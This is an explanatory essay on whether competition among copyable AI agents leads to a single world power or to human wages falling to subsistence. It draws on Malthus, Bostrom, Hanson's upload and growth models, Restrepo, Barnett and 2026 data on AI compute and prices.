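# Whether competition among AI agents leads to a singleton or to subsistence wages for humans

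## The claim that there are only two outcomes

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on its own, and anyone with enough hardware can run a second copy of it. Writers on the long-run future have asked what will happen to human workers once such programs can do every job that people do. One answer is that competition leaves only two outcomes. In the first, a single decision-making power forms and halts the competition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named such a power a singleton. In the second, human wages fall to subsistence, the income a person needs to stay alive, and perhaps lower. The English economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth holds wages near subsistence, and a population of AI workers could grow far faster than any human one. The claim concerns the limit case, meaning the state that competition would tend toward if nothing interrupted it, however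 long that took.

### The 2015 exchange

A compact version of the claim appeared in January 2015 in *Superintelligence 17*, an online reading group organiser's summary of chapter 11 of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The chapter deals with futures in which no single agent takes over the world. According to the summary, its forecast assumes the rapid arrival of cheap substitutes for human labour, little regulation, and strong protection of property rights. Under those conditions, human labour earns roughly the price of the substitutes, which may be less than a human can live on. Capital, including the AI systems, earns all of the income.

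The organiser then asked whether readers were convinced that human wages would fall below subsistence in the long run without a singleton "or some other powerful forces". One participant said yes, because the evolutionary arguments "seem clear enough", and thought the more interesting question was how soon. The only guess in the thread was "relatively quickly", from someone who admitted having little evidence. Another participant mostly agreed, but replied that the limit case matters more than the timeline. This participant saw only one reasonably likely third outcome, a catastrophe that destroys the economy before any singleton forms, such as an engineered plague that kills all humans.

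Neither participant took up the organiser's phrase about other powerful forces, which could cover anything short of a singleton that might also hold wages up. Both were also more confident than the writers they drew on. A decade earlier, in *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) had made the evolutionary case only conditionally. He said he was not predicting the bad outcome, and he saw no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that evolution leads there by default. His main worry was that competition would eliminate beings capable of enjoying their lives, whatever happened to human wages.

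### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

The definition leaves open who holds these powers and how. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine whose plans no other entity can thwart. Bostrom also counted some arrangements that have no government. For example, a moral code might require its followers to favour other followers. Once enough agents have adopted it and can tell who complies, the holdouts do better by joining, so the code may spread to everyone. It is then a singleton if it is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour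 across the whole world.

A singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could choose its policies. A machine singleton might enforce a few background rules and otherwise stay almost invisible. All types of singleton can solve coordination problems on a global scale. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within its reach.

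In a multipolar outcome, several independent powers persist and none can overrule the rest. Almost by definition, the future holds either a singleton or a multipolar outcome, since a world with any powers in it has either one at the top or several. The substantive claim is that every lasting multipolar world ends with human wages at or below subsistence. Bostrom's broad definition of a singleton makes this easier to defend because it rules out some potential counterexamples. For instance, he would count a permanent treaty among AI powers as a singleton if it enforced itself well enough.

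A singleton and subsistence wages can also occur together. Bostrom wrote that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and one that didn't care about human workers could let their wages fall as far as they would in a competitive market.

### Malthus's mechanism

*An Essay on the Principle of Population* by Malthus describes an economy in which all the workers are human. It begins with a country whose food supply supports its people in reasonable comfort. The population grows before the food supply does, so food that fed seven million must now feed seven and a half or eight. There are more labourers than the work requires, so wages fall. Food prices rise, and people put off marriage until the population stops growing. Meanwhile, cheap labour encourages farmers to hire more workers and farm new land, until the food supply again matches the population. Labourers are then comfortable, families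 grow, and the cycle repeats. Wages rise and fall, but no improvement lasts. The resting point, which economists call the Malthusian limit, comes when the population has grown so much that each worker earns only enough to live on.

The cycle arises because population can grow faster than food production. Malthus supposed that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while food production grows by at most a fixed amount in that time. If seven million people start with just enough food, and production rises by enough to feed another seven million every 25 years, then after a century there would be 112 million people and food for 35 million.

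A modern version replaces food with a wage equation. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used the following form for pre-industrial England:

W = (1 − α) · A · (Z / L)^α

Here W is the real wage, A is productivity, L is the number of workers and Z is the amount of land. Land is a fixed factor, an input that investment cannot increase. The equation assumes that employers compete for workers and so pay them their marginal product, the extra output that one more worker adds. That extra output shrinks as more people work the same land, and α measures how strongly. The three economists estimated α at 0.70 by comparing wages and population just before and just after the Black Death. At that value, doubling the workforce cuts the wage by about 38 percent, and halving it raises the wage by about 62 percent. Wages rise only while productivity grows faster than α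 times the rate of population growth. For instance, population growth of about 3 percent per decade cancels out productivity growth of 2 percent per decade.

### Why wages escaped for two centuries

Wages in industrial countries have nevertheless climbed far above subsistence, partly because productivity began to grow. Bouscasse and colleagues found no productivity growth in England before 1600, then about 2 percent per decade until 1800 and 5 percent per decade between 1810 and 1860. Land also mattered less once steam power replaced energy that had come from the soil, so α shrank and extra people depressed wages less. Finally, a doubling of real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, so modest productivity growth could keep wages well above their old level for centuries.

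Bostrom attributed the escape to two limits on population growth. People want fewer children than they could support, and human children take a long time to be born and grow up. He regarded the first limit as temporary, because groups that want large families leave more descendants. His example was the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that rejects birth control and averages nine children per woman. Bostrom (2009) wrote that "Malthus would eventually be vindicated" if human living conditions somehow froze in their present state.

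For software, the second brake disappears as well. Bostrom was writing mainly about uploads, which are working computer copies of particular human brains, but he extended the point to AI. A copy is an adult from the moment it starts, and he thought a population of copies might double in days or less. In practice hardware limits growth, since every running copy needs chips and electricity. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in the capacity to run AI agents at 4.6 times in a year, which means it doubles every five and a half months, compared with the 25 years Malthus assumed for human populations.

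### Three wage levels

Talk of wages falling "to subsistence" can refer to two quite different amounts, and both differ from what people earn now.

Today's wage is the easiest to measure. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026), the median full-time worker in the United States earned $1,232 a week in the third quarter of 2026.

The usual measure of human subsistence is the extreme poverty line. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) sets it at $3.00 per person per day, in 2021 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. This is the median of the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries, and such lines typically cover basic food, clothing and shelter. Bare survival costs somewhat less, since about 838 million people lived below the line in 2022. Adjusted for US inflation since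 2021, the line is roughly $26 a week, and the median American wage is nearly fifty times as high.

The remaining level is what an AI worker costs to run in hardware, energy and upkeep, which is the machine counterpart of subsistence. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure for one kind of work, research calculations in theoretical physics. It tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each. A physicist who had to match that price could charge only about $3 for what might be a full day's work, which is close to the World Bank's line.

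The comparison is rough because the $3 is a price for usage, which can differ from the running cost, and it covers a calculation that someone has already formulated. Chandra and colleagues point out that human experts are still needed for the earlier steps of choosing the theory and asking the right questions. But the research group Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling by a factor of 13 a year.

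Competition from AI workers pushes human wages toward the cost of running an AI worker, but economic theory doesn't imply that this cost is below human subsistence. If an AI worker cost $100 a day to run and did the work of one person, human wages could settle at around $100 a day, far above the poverty line. The prediction that wages will fall below subsistence therefore depends on the engineering claim that a machine costs less to run than a person doing the same work needs to live on.

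Wages alone don't determine how well people live, because people may also receive rent, dividends, gifts or payments from a government. In the forecast of chapter 11, human labour loses its value while humans who own capital become very wealthy. Those who own none depend on charity or redistribution, and could starve without it.

### The argument in five premises

The case for only two outcomes can now be written as a list.

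1. Once an AI agent can do a job, another copy costs little to make and run, so the number of AI workers can grow as fast as the hardware does.
2. An employer who can get the same work from an AI worker will not pay a human more than the AI worker costs.
3. Agents that hold back from copying themselves, or that spend their earnings on something other than growth, become an ever smaller part of the population, because the others multiply faster.
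4. Energy, matter and space are finite, so they cannot keep pace forever with a population that keeps doubling.
5. Only a singleton can stop the process, because any lesser power that restrains itself loses ground to rivals that do not.

If all five premises hold and machines are cheaper to sustain than people, then a world without a singleton tends toward human wages below subsistence. But the premises come from different fields, and one can be false while the others are true.

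The first two premises are economic, and the economist Robin Hanson's models of a labour market with copied workers show that they can push human wages down without evolution. Recent evidence favours the first. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity now under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. The second is more open to dispute. *Superintelligence 17* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects smart machines always to complement human labour, making it more valuable. On his view, the people who work well with machines become extremely wealthy and pay others to be their coaches, therapists and personal servants. The organiser replied that machines have indeed raised wages for a long time, but that a machine able to do everything a human can do leaves little reason for a human to earn more than the machine's running cost.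 The disagreement depends on whether buyers will pay extra for a human, because if they will, the machine is not a full substitute and the second premise fails for that work.

The third premise rules out the possibility that AI agents or their owners stop making copies while wages are still high. It requires that agents differ in how much they limit their copying and that copies inherit the difference. One participant in the 2015 thread raised a similar doubt about humans, asking whether people would respond to falling wages by having fewer children or more.

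Another participant proposed space travel as an answer to the fourth premise: if humans spread through the universe faster than their numbers grow, everyone can stay ahead of the Malthusian trap. The reply was that the volume within reach grows at most as the cube of time, while a population can grow exponentially. Bostrom makes the same point in a note. Between the first doubling period and the hundredth, the reachable volume grows a millionfold, while a population that doubles every period grows by a factor of more than 10^29. This arithmetic proves that exponential growth must end, but not whether it ends because agents run out of resources or because they choose to stop earlier. The argument needs the third premise to settle that.

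Bostrom supports the fifth premise by arguing that a local power that controls evolution within its own borders still has to compete with its neighbours, so selection acts among the powers instead. This political claim would fail if a power could protect itself without matching its rivals' growth.

Another objection from 2015 applies to the whole list. A participant suggested that constant theft might keep redistributing resources, so that the world never settles into its limit case, just as a system at a high enough temperature never settles into its lowest-energy state. The five premises describe where the process leads if nobody disturbs it, but many armed and competing powers may disturb it often. That would not necessarily help human workers, since thieves could take their property as easily as anyone else's.

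## How copying AI workers pushes wages toward their running cost

Cheap copying and cost-conscious employers are enough to lower the wage in a single trade. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) showed this using the example of an upload who practises contract law.

### The contract lawyer

The lawyer doesn't care whether the world contains more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her belongings, and the copy would start with only her skills. Hanson thought she might agree if she expected the copy's life to be worth living, which requires that it earn enough for some minimum standard of living.

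If the wage is far enough above the minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its new brain and body and repay the loan out of its earnings. The original lawyer or an outside investor can lend the money, so the lawyer's savings don't limit the number of copies.

Suppose contract lawyers earn $100 an hour, and one who can be copied would accept a life on $10 an hour. If loan repayments for each copy come to $5 per hour worked, a copy is worth making at any wage above $15. Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the wage a little, so copying continues until the wage falls to $15. Lawyers who refuse to work for less than $60 leave the trade once the wage drops below that.

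Hanson concluded that if even a few uploads reason this way, the wage quickly falls to near the lowest that any one of them will accept. There are then more lawyers than before, but many of the earlier ones have lost their jobs, and a large fraction of those working are copies of one person. The wage falls even if most uploads refuse to copy themselves, because the work goes to those who agree.

Several things would slow the fall in wages. People learn most jobs by watching and working with colleagues, so a labour market takes time to absorb newcomers. Early uploads would lack ordinary bodies, so Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers. A large family of copies might think too much alike to do well in creative trades, though he thought standardised workers could have an advantage in contract law, especially in building a reputation. Where no upload knows a trade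 yet, investors won't fund a copy unless the wage also covers the cost of learning it.

### Free entry is enough

None of this requires evolution. The lawyer's preferences stay the same, her copies need not differ from her, and the wage can reach her minimum without many generations of copying. Hanson treated changes in uploads' values as a separate, later process that could lower that minimum.

The mechanism depends on free entry, meaning that anyone willing to supply another worker at the going wage can do so. A government could block entry by banning copies or taxing them heavily. Lenders might refuse to finance copies if they had no legal way to collect their debts. The willing copiers might also agree to make fewer copies. Hanson specified in a footnote that there must be too many of them to conspire to keep their wages high. He expected some copy families to decide centrally how many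 copies to make, so that they could recover what they had spent on training by charging well above the cost of one more copy, as software companies already do.

AI agents differ from uploads in two ways. The lawyer's $10 minimum reflects what she wants from life, whereas a company that owns an AI agent has no such preference. It gains from starting another copy whenever customers will pay more than the cost of hardware and electricity, so that running cost becomes the wage floor. But a few companies own the strongest AI models, while almost anyone might volunteer to become an upload, so an agreement to limit supply is easier to imagine among AI companies than among uploads.

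### Hanson's growth model

A collapse of pay in one trade need not spread to the rest of the economy. Displaced lawyers can look for other work, and cheap legal services leave their clients with more to spend. To study the whole economy, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, adapted a standard model of growth:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour and M is ordinary computers. K covers all other capital, including education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. An α of 0.25, for instance, means that 1 percent more labour yields about 0.25 percent more output. Hanson assumed the exponents add up to less than one, so doubling every input less than doubles output. He chose this and other assumptions to keep his estimates conservative.

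Machine workers enter the model through labour:

L = H + U

H is human labour, and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to substitute for it. The plus sign expresses the main assumption, that an employer can replace a unit of H with a unit of U and lose nothing. Ordinary computers instead multiply labour in the first equation, so having more of them makes each worker more valuable.

Investors choose between ordinary capital, ordinary computers and machine workers. Both kinds of machine cost P per unit, and P falls over time. Someone who buys a machine gives up the interest on the money and also loses value as newer machines get cheaper. The purchase therefore pays only if the machine earns, each year,

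(I + d) · P

where I is the interest rate and d is the yearly rate at which P falls. While labour earns less than this, nobody builds machine workers and U is zero. Once labour earns enough, investors build them. If wages then rose above (I + d) · P, investors would build more, and the extra labour would push wages back down. If wages fell below it, they would buy ordinary computers instead. Humans and machines do the same work in this model, so they earn the same wage, and that wage follows P. The result holds whether the machines are independent and repay loans, like the contract lawyer's copies, or belong to the investors outright.

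Suppose a machine costs $100,000, the interest rate is 5 percent, and computer prices halve every two years. Prices then fall at a continuous rate of about 35 percent a year, so the machine must earn about $40,000 a year to cover interest and depreciation. Two years later, an equivalent machine costs $50,000 and the wage is about $20,000. Only a very rapid rise in interest rates could offset the decline.

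An hourly wage of $50 that falls with P at this speed reaches $2 after 9.3 years, because a 25-fold fall takes a little over four and a half halvings. At $2 an hour, a 40-hour week pays $80, still about three times the extreme poverty line. The wage would fall below that line after about twelve and a half years. It would stop falling sooner if P stopped falling, or if buyers reserved some work for humans.

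### From 4.3 to 45 percent growth

The same model implies that output grows much faster once machines supply most of the labour. Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed that the human population grows by 1.5 percent a year, that general technology improves by 1 percent a year, and that computer prices halve every two years. Before machine workers appear, output grows at the rate

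(growth of A + α · growth of H + γ · d) / (1 − β − γ)

With his numbers this is (1% + 0.375% + 0.69%) / 0.48, or 4.3 percent a year, and the economy doubles every 16 years.

After the change, humans supply a negligible part of all labour, so the term for human population growth disappears. Labour now gets cheaper at the same rate as computers, and their exponents add up to 0.27. The growth rate becomes (1% + 9.4%) / 0.23, or 45 percent a year, with a doubling time of 18 months. Growth is ten times faster because the numerator rises fivefold and the denominator halves. The denominator halves because the economy can turn extra output into more labour as well as more capital, which then produces more output.

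These figures also imply that total labour more than doubles every year. Output grows more slowly, so output per worker falls during the boom. Human incomes could still rise quickly if humans kept a constant share of the capital.

The growth rates depend heavily on the inputs. Raising the exponents by 20 percent, while lowering general technological progress to keep growth before the change about the same, cuts the doubling time after the change to under six months. In a version where technology improves with production experience, reducing the human exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 the model no longer has a steady growth rate. The link between wages and P is more robust because it follows from perfect substitution and from investors seeking the best return.

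Hanson argued that such fast growth was plausible by extrapolating from economic history. The extrapolation gave a median date of around 2025 for the economy to start doubling every one or two years, though he said the uncertainties were large. World output still grew by a few percent that year.

### Why wages rise before they fall

In the simplest version of the model, machines go from doing no human jobs to competing for all of them at once. Hanson then built a more gradual version with a continuous range of jobs, each of which a human or a computer can do. Humans have a larger advantage in some jobs than in others. Computers do the jobs where that advantage is smallest, and humans do the rest. As computers get cheaper, they take over more jobs.

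Each job also complements all the others. If a computer does a firm's accounts better, the work of its sales staff becomes more valuable. The wage in this version is

wage = ρ · (1 − b) · Y / H

where b is the fraction of jobs that computers do and ρ measures how much all the jobs together contribute to output. Automation raises Y, which raises the wage, but it also shrinks 1 − b, the fraction of jobs left for humans.

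Wages can rise for a long time as computers take over more jobs, and then fall. When the share of jobs done by computers goes from 1 to 2 percent, humans lose about one in a hundred of their jobs, and ordinary growth in output easily makes up for the effect on wages. When the share goes from 98 to 99 percent, humans lose half of their remaining jobs, and output would have to double to keep wages from falling.

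The human wage also equals what a computer earns multiplied by the human advantage in the border job, so human wages can fall more slowly than computer prices. In one of Hanson's examples, the human advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th. Computer prices halve every two years, and output per person grows by 22 percent a year. Computers then go from doing 25 percent of jobs to 75 percent in four years. Computer prices fall by three quarters in that time, but human wages fall by only about a quarter because the human advantage in the border job triples.

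Wages after that depend on the last few jobs, and Hanson's equations allow two outcomes. If the human advantage has a ceiling, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices. If it has no ceiling and grows quickly enough from one job to the next, wages could keep rising.

He compared the change from complement to substitute with what happened to horses, an example he traced to computer and robotics researchers. Carriages made horses' strength more useful, but cars later replaced it. Bostrom used the same comparison in "Of horses and men", a section in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*. Horses earn no wages, but the cost of their food and stabling is equivalent to a subsistence wage, and an owner has an economic reason to keep a horse only while its work is worth more than that.

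Participants in the discussion of *Superintelligence 17* liked the analogy between human workers and horses. One wrote that horses had lost 95 percent of their jobs and that people would lose at least as large a share to superintelligence. Another concluded more cautiously that a long upward trend in demand for a kind of worker can break down, but noted that history offers few similar cases. The cautious reading is better because horses could do only a few kinds of work and couldn't train for a new occupation when cars arrived. A person who loses one job can move to another that machines still do worse, as long as such jobs exist.

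### The wage formula of *The Age of Em*

The growth model leaves out what it costs to train a worker for a particular job. Hanson included this in a formula he gave while writing the book that became *The Age of Em*. An em is a brain emulation, his later term for an upload. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he said that the wage for each type of job must fall to the sum of:

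- the cost of renting and running enough hardware for one em
- the cost of training an em for the job, divided by the number of trained copies
- whatever extra payment it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job.

The number of copies can matter more than anything else in this calculation. Suppose that training an em in a specialism costs $10 million and that each copy then works 10,000 hours. If only one copy is needed, training adds $1,000 to the cost of each hour of work. With a thousand copies it adds $1, and with a million it adds a tenth of a cent. Human workers can't share their training costs like this, since every new lawyer has to go through law school. Em wages would therefore fall closest to the hardware cost in common jobs and stay highest in the rarest specialisms.

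The extra payment exists because a single em who knew a trade would have no competitor and could charge far more than its costs. A second em with the same skills removes that power, provided the two don't collude. Hanson's 1994 case set a stricter condition, requiring enough copiers to make collusion impractical.

The hardware cost of an hour's work also depends on how much the worker rests. An em that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen needs hardware for all 24 hours. A copy that works for eight hours and then ends costs a third as much per hour of work, and Hanson expected most em workers to be such copies. AI agents need no rest, so their owners get the same saving without ending any copies.

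Hanson thought that wages under these conditions would be far below what humans need to survive. He agreed that minimum wage laws could keep wages up, but he expected such laws to disadvantage the places that adopted them and tempt businesses to use hidden copies.

### Supply and prices in 2026

Hanson's arguments rely on a supply of machine workers that can grow very quickly and on machine work that keeps getting cheaper. Data on AI from 2026 support both premises.

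According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations.

The capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 (90 percent range 4.2 to 5.1), compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A Russian-language article, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), explains that the estimate measures how many agent requests a chip could handle at once, given its memory and connections as well as its speed. When Epoch AI checked one leading chip with a real model, actual throughput was about half the calculated capacity. Growth will probably slow, because the latest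 chip generation multiplied capacity per chip by eight and the next should multiply it by about 2.2.

In Hanson's example, labour grows about 2.2-fold a year after machines take over. World computing capacity is already growing faster than that, yet economic growth has not jumped. This is consistent with his model, in which even fast-growing computing capacity adds little to output while machines do only a small fraction of the jobs.

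In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, to estimate how many AI chips manufacturers could make from 2025 to 2027. If all those chips ran today's most capable models without a break, they could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, or 8 billion with a cheaper model. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The comparison counts hours and ignores the quality of the work, and delays in building data centres could delay the chips' use.

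Li and Bye were less sure that customers would want so many agents. If only a fifth of the hardware served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold every year. This could produce a glut of AI agents. Owners who have already paid for their chips would then do better to run them at any price above the cost of electricity and upkeep than to leave them idle, so the price of machine work could temporarily fall below the full cost of supplying it.

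The closest measure of Hanson's P is the price of chip performance. Epoch AI found that the performance a dollar buys rose by about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90 percent range for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, which includes the two-year doubling time Hanson assumed in the 1990s. Part of today's price is profit that more competition might remove. At the end of 2025 the average dollar bought about 1.4 trillion operations per second, measured in bits, while a dollar spent on one of Google's chips bought 3.6 trillion. This comparison exaggerates Google's advantage because Epoch AI priced its chips near the cost of procuring them, but Nvidia's high margins account for some of the difference.

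Employers care about the price of finished work, however, and better software has made that price fall much faster than the price of computing power. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. They estimate that the price of AI falls 13-fold a year, six times the pace for computing power. At that rate, a $50,000 car would cost $296 after two years.

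Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the cost of matching a record score falls by about 66 percent a quarter at first and by 32 percent a quarter after two years. This may be because developers can charge a premium for a new ability until rivals catch up. If so, the price falls faster than the cost of supplying the ability.

The choice of measure makes a large difference to how quickly a wage would fall once AI could do the whole job at the human price:

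| Fall in the price of machine work | Time for a $50 wage to reach $2 |
|---|---|
| Halves every two years (Hanson) | 9.3 years |
| Halves every 1.7 years (Epoch AI, chips) | about 8 years |
| Falls 32 percent a quarter (Hindustan Times, older abilities) | about 2 years |
| Falls 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, all five tests) | about 15 months |

The last two rows are based on the assumption that the price of doing a real job falls as fast as the price of reaching a given test score. Developers may tune their models to well-known tests, and a job usually includes tasks that no test covers, so actual wages would probably fall more slowly.

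Shortages can also push prices up for a while. Epoch AI warned in May 2026 that a shortage of computing power was probably near, particularly for agents' long tasks. It expected access to the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper ones. During a shortage, human wages would rise with the rental price of AI, giving workers some relief until chip production caught up.

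### What such data can show about the limit case

These measurements each cover one to five years, but the claim about wages is about the limit case. They can't establish that AI will learn to do every job, or that current trends will last. If the capacity to run agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it would be about four million times larger after a decade, but shortages of energy or materials would very likely slow the growth before then.

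Employment statistics are harder to interpret than figures on chips. In the gradual version of Hanson's model, computers displace people from border jobs throughout, even during the long period when the average wage is rising. A drop in hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI would therefore be consistent with either rising or falling wages in the future. Wage growth today wouldn't refute the prediction for the limit case either, because wages in the model grow until computers do a large share of the work.

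If average human wages fell for several years while economic growth sped up, that would be strong evidence that machines had become substitutes for human labour in general. In a recession, by contrast, wages and output can fall together, and both tend to rise while machines mainly complement people. The evidence might come late, since in Hanson's example computers go from a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in four years.

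## Where wages settle in the long run

Hanson's models tie the human wage to the cost of a machine worker but don't determine how low wages finally go. Two later answers appear to contradict each other. Restrepo (2025) concluded in *We Won’t be Missed* that wages would on average end up higher than before machines could do every job. Barnett (2025), in the Epoch AI essay *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, estimated a roughly two-in-three chance that human wages fall below subsistence within a century.

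Barnett and Restrepo both start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work humans do, including physical work. They reach different results mainly because Barnett's economy needs land, which is in fixed supply, while Restrepo's uses only human labour and compute, the total computing capacity available to run AI systems.

### Paying workers for the compute they save

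Restrepo's economy consists of many kinds of work, and either people or computers can do each of them:

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω) / α(ω)

For each kind of work ω, X is the amount done, L is the human labour used, and Q is the compute used. Replacing one unit of human labour takes α units of compute, and α varies with the kind of work. Total output depends on all the X's and has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every X doubles output.

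The model's premises are that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work and that the supply of compute grows without limit. These premises don't imply that computers will take every job, since replacing a person may use more compute than the job is worth.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Output cannot grow forever unless bottleneck work grows too or becomes infinitely valuable. Producing energy, feeding people and advancing science are likely examples of bottleneck work. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality or perhaps academic economics, can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows.

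Computers end up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work. If people alone kept doing one kind, then as compute grew, the economy would produce more and more of everything else but no more of that work. An extra unit of that work would eventually be worth more than the compute needed to do it. Competing firms would then move some compute to it, which would raise output.

From then on, a worker who does one unit of work ω frees α(ω) units of compute for use elsewhere. People earn most in the job where replacing them takes the most compute. Restrepo calls that amount the compute-equivalent units of skill s, or CEU(s). If all work is bottleneck work, people in effect contribute to a single pool of compute, and constant returns make output proportional to the size of the pool:

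Y = A · [Q + Σ CEU(s) · H(s)]

H(s) is the number of people with skill s, and A is the output from one more unit of compute. Each worker then earns

wage(s) = A · CEU(s)

Before AGI, compute and human skill can make each other more valuable, so more compute raises wages. After AGI, more compute adds to output without making human skill more valuable, so wages don't change. People who do supplementary work not done by computers earn less than A · CEU(s), because employers would switch to compute at any higher wage.

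The labour share, the fraction of total income paid as wages, falls to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers could one day perform 10^54. At the lower figure, eight billion brains perform about 10^26 operations a second, so human workers would earn about one part in 10^28 of total income. Their wages could still be as high as before, because total income would have grown so much.

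### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo also argued that total wages cannot end up lower than in an economy without AGI. A small group of workers with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce could move to a zone without AGI and work there as people did before. Under constant returns, they would produce as much as they used to earn. If that were more than they earn in the AGI economy, the move would raise total output. But competitive markets already produce as much as possible, so wages with AGI must be at least as high as the old ones.

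The comparison starts from an economy with no compute. In a published comment, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubted that workers would also gain if today's partly automated economy became fully automated. They noted that wages have historically fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. They also warned that people might stop receiving the market value of their work if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

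Total wages can rise even when some workers lose a lot. In Restrepo's model, if AI gains new abilities in sudden jumps, workers' pay falls as soon as computers can do the last of their tasks. If a shortage of compute slows automation instead, wages adjust gradually and their total keeps rising.

The zone's inhabitants would also have to outbid the AGI economy for land, energy and materials, and Restrepo acknowledged that the argument fails if such inputs are scarce. He expected the harm to be small because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. The economists Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, were less confident. Benzell called the missing resource an "obvious omission" and imagined people returning to the forest to live off their own work and finding that an AI economy had already used up the wood.

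### A fixed factor and no starvation floor

Barnett included land in the production function:

Y = T · L^a · K^b · W^c

T is technology, L is labour, K is capital and W is land. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land doubles output. But the supply of land is fixed, and if only labour and capital double, output less than doubles and wages fall. With AGI, the number of workers can grow far faster than human births would allow, so wages could fall very far.

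Better technology can offset this, and Barnett thought it might well do so for many years after AGI arrives. He was pessimistic about the long run because technology has physical limits. Growth of only 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, the scarcity of land determines wages, as it did before the Industrial Revolution.

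AGI also removes the wage floor that starvation once set. In Malthus's economy, wages below subsistence kill workers, and the survivors' wages recover because labour is scarcer. When machines can do all the work, the death of human workers hardly changes the supply of labour, so wages can keep falling to a machine's running cost. Barnett expected this cost to be below human subsistence. A machine that doesn't tire or lose concentration would produce more than a person even if both used the same amount of energy.

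Barnett put the chance that wages fall below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. The earlier risk comes less from a shortage of land than from a shortage of railways and factories, which take longer to build than computers, so the number of AI workers could grow faster than the equipment they need. Both estimates allow for technical progress, laws that protect human workers and customers who prefer them. Benzell and Fradkin were more optimistic, giving probabilities of 70 and 80 percent that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today. All of these numbers are personal guesses rather than results from a model.

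### Adding land to the compute economy

A single equation can represent both arguments:

Y = T · N^a · W^(1−a)

N is compute plus human labour, with the labour measured in compute. W is land, which here stands for everything in fixed supply. If a equals 1, land has no effect and the wage changes only with technology, as in Restrepo's model. If a is even slightly below 1, the wage falls as N grows, as Barnett argued. In a competitive market, 1 − a is also the share of total income that goes to landowners.

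One more unit of N adds a · T · (W/N)^(1−a) to output, and a worker earns this amount for each unit of compute needed to replace them. The wage in goods is therefore proportional to T · (W/N)^(1−a). The wage equation for pre-industrial England had the same form, with an exponent of 0.70 on land.

The rent on a unit of land is (1 − a) · T · (N/W)^a. Dividing the wage by the rent gives the wage measured in land, which varies as

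W / N

T cancels out because technology that makes the whole economy more productive raises rents and wages by the same proportion, so a day's wages rent no more land than before.

With Restrepo's figures, N grows from about 10^26 to 10^54, and the wage measured in land falls by a factor of 10^28. The wage measured in goods falls much less, by an amount that depends on land's share of income. The last column applies this smaller fall to the median full-time wage in the United States, $1,232 a week.

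| Land's share of income | Fall in the wage measured in goods | US median weekly wage afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 3.6-fold | about $340 |
| 5 percent | 25-fold | about $49 |
| 10 percent | 630-fold | about $2 |

The median American would reach the extreme poverty line, about $26 a week, at a land share of 6 percent. Workers in poorer countries would reach it at a lower share. The equation also assumes that land's share stays constant. If land became harder to replace as N grew, its share would rise and wages would fall faster.

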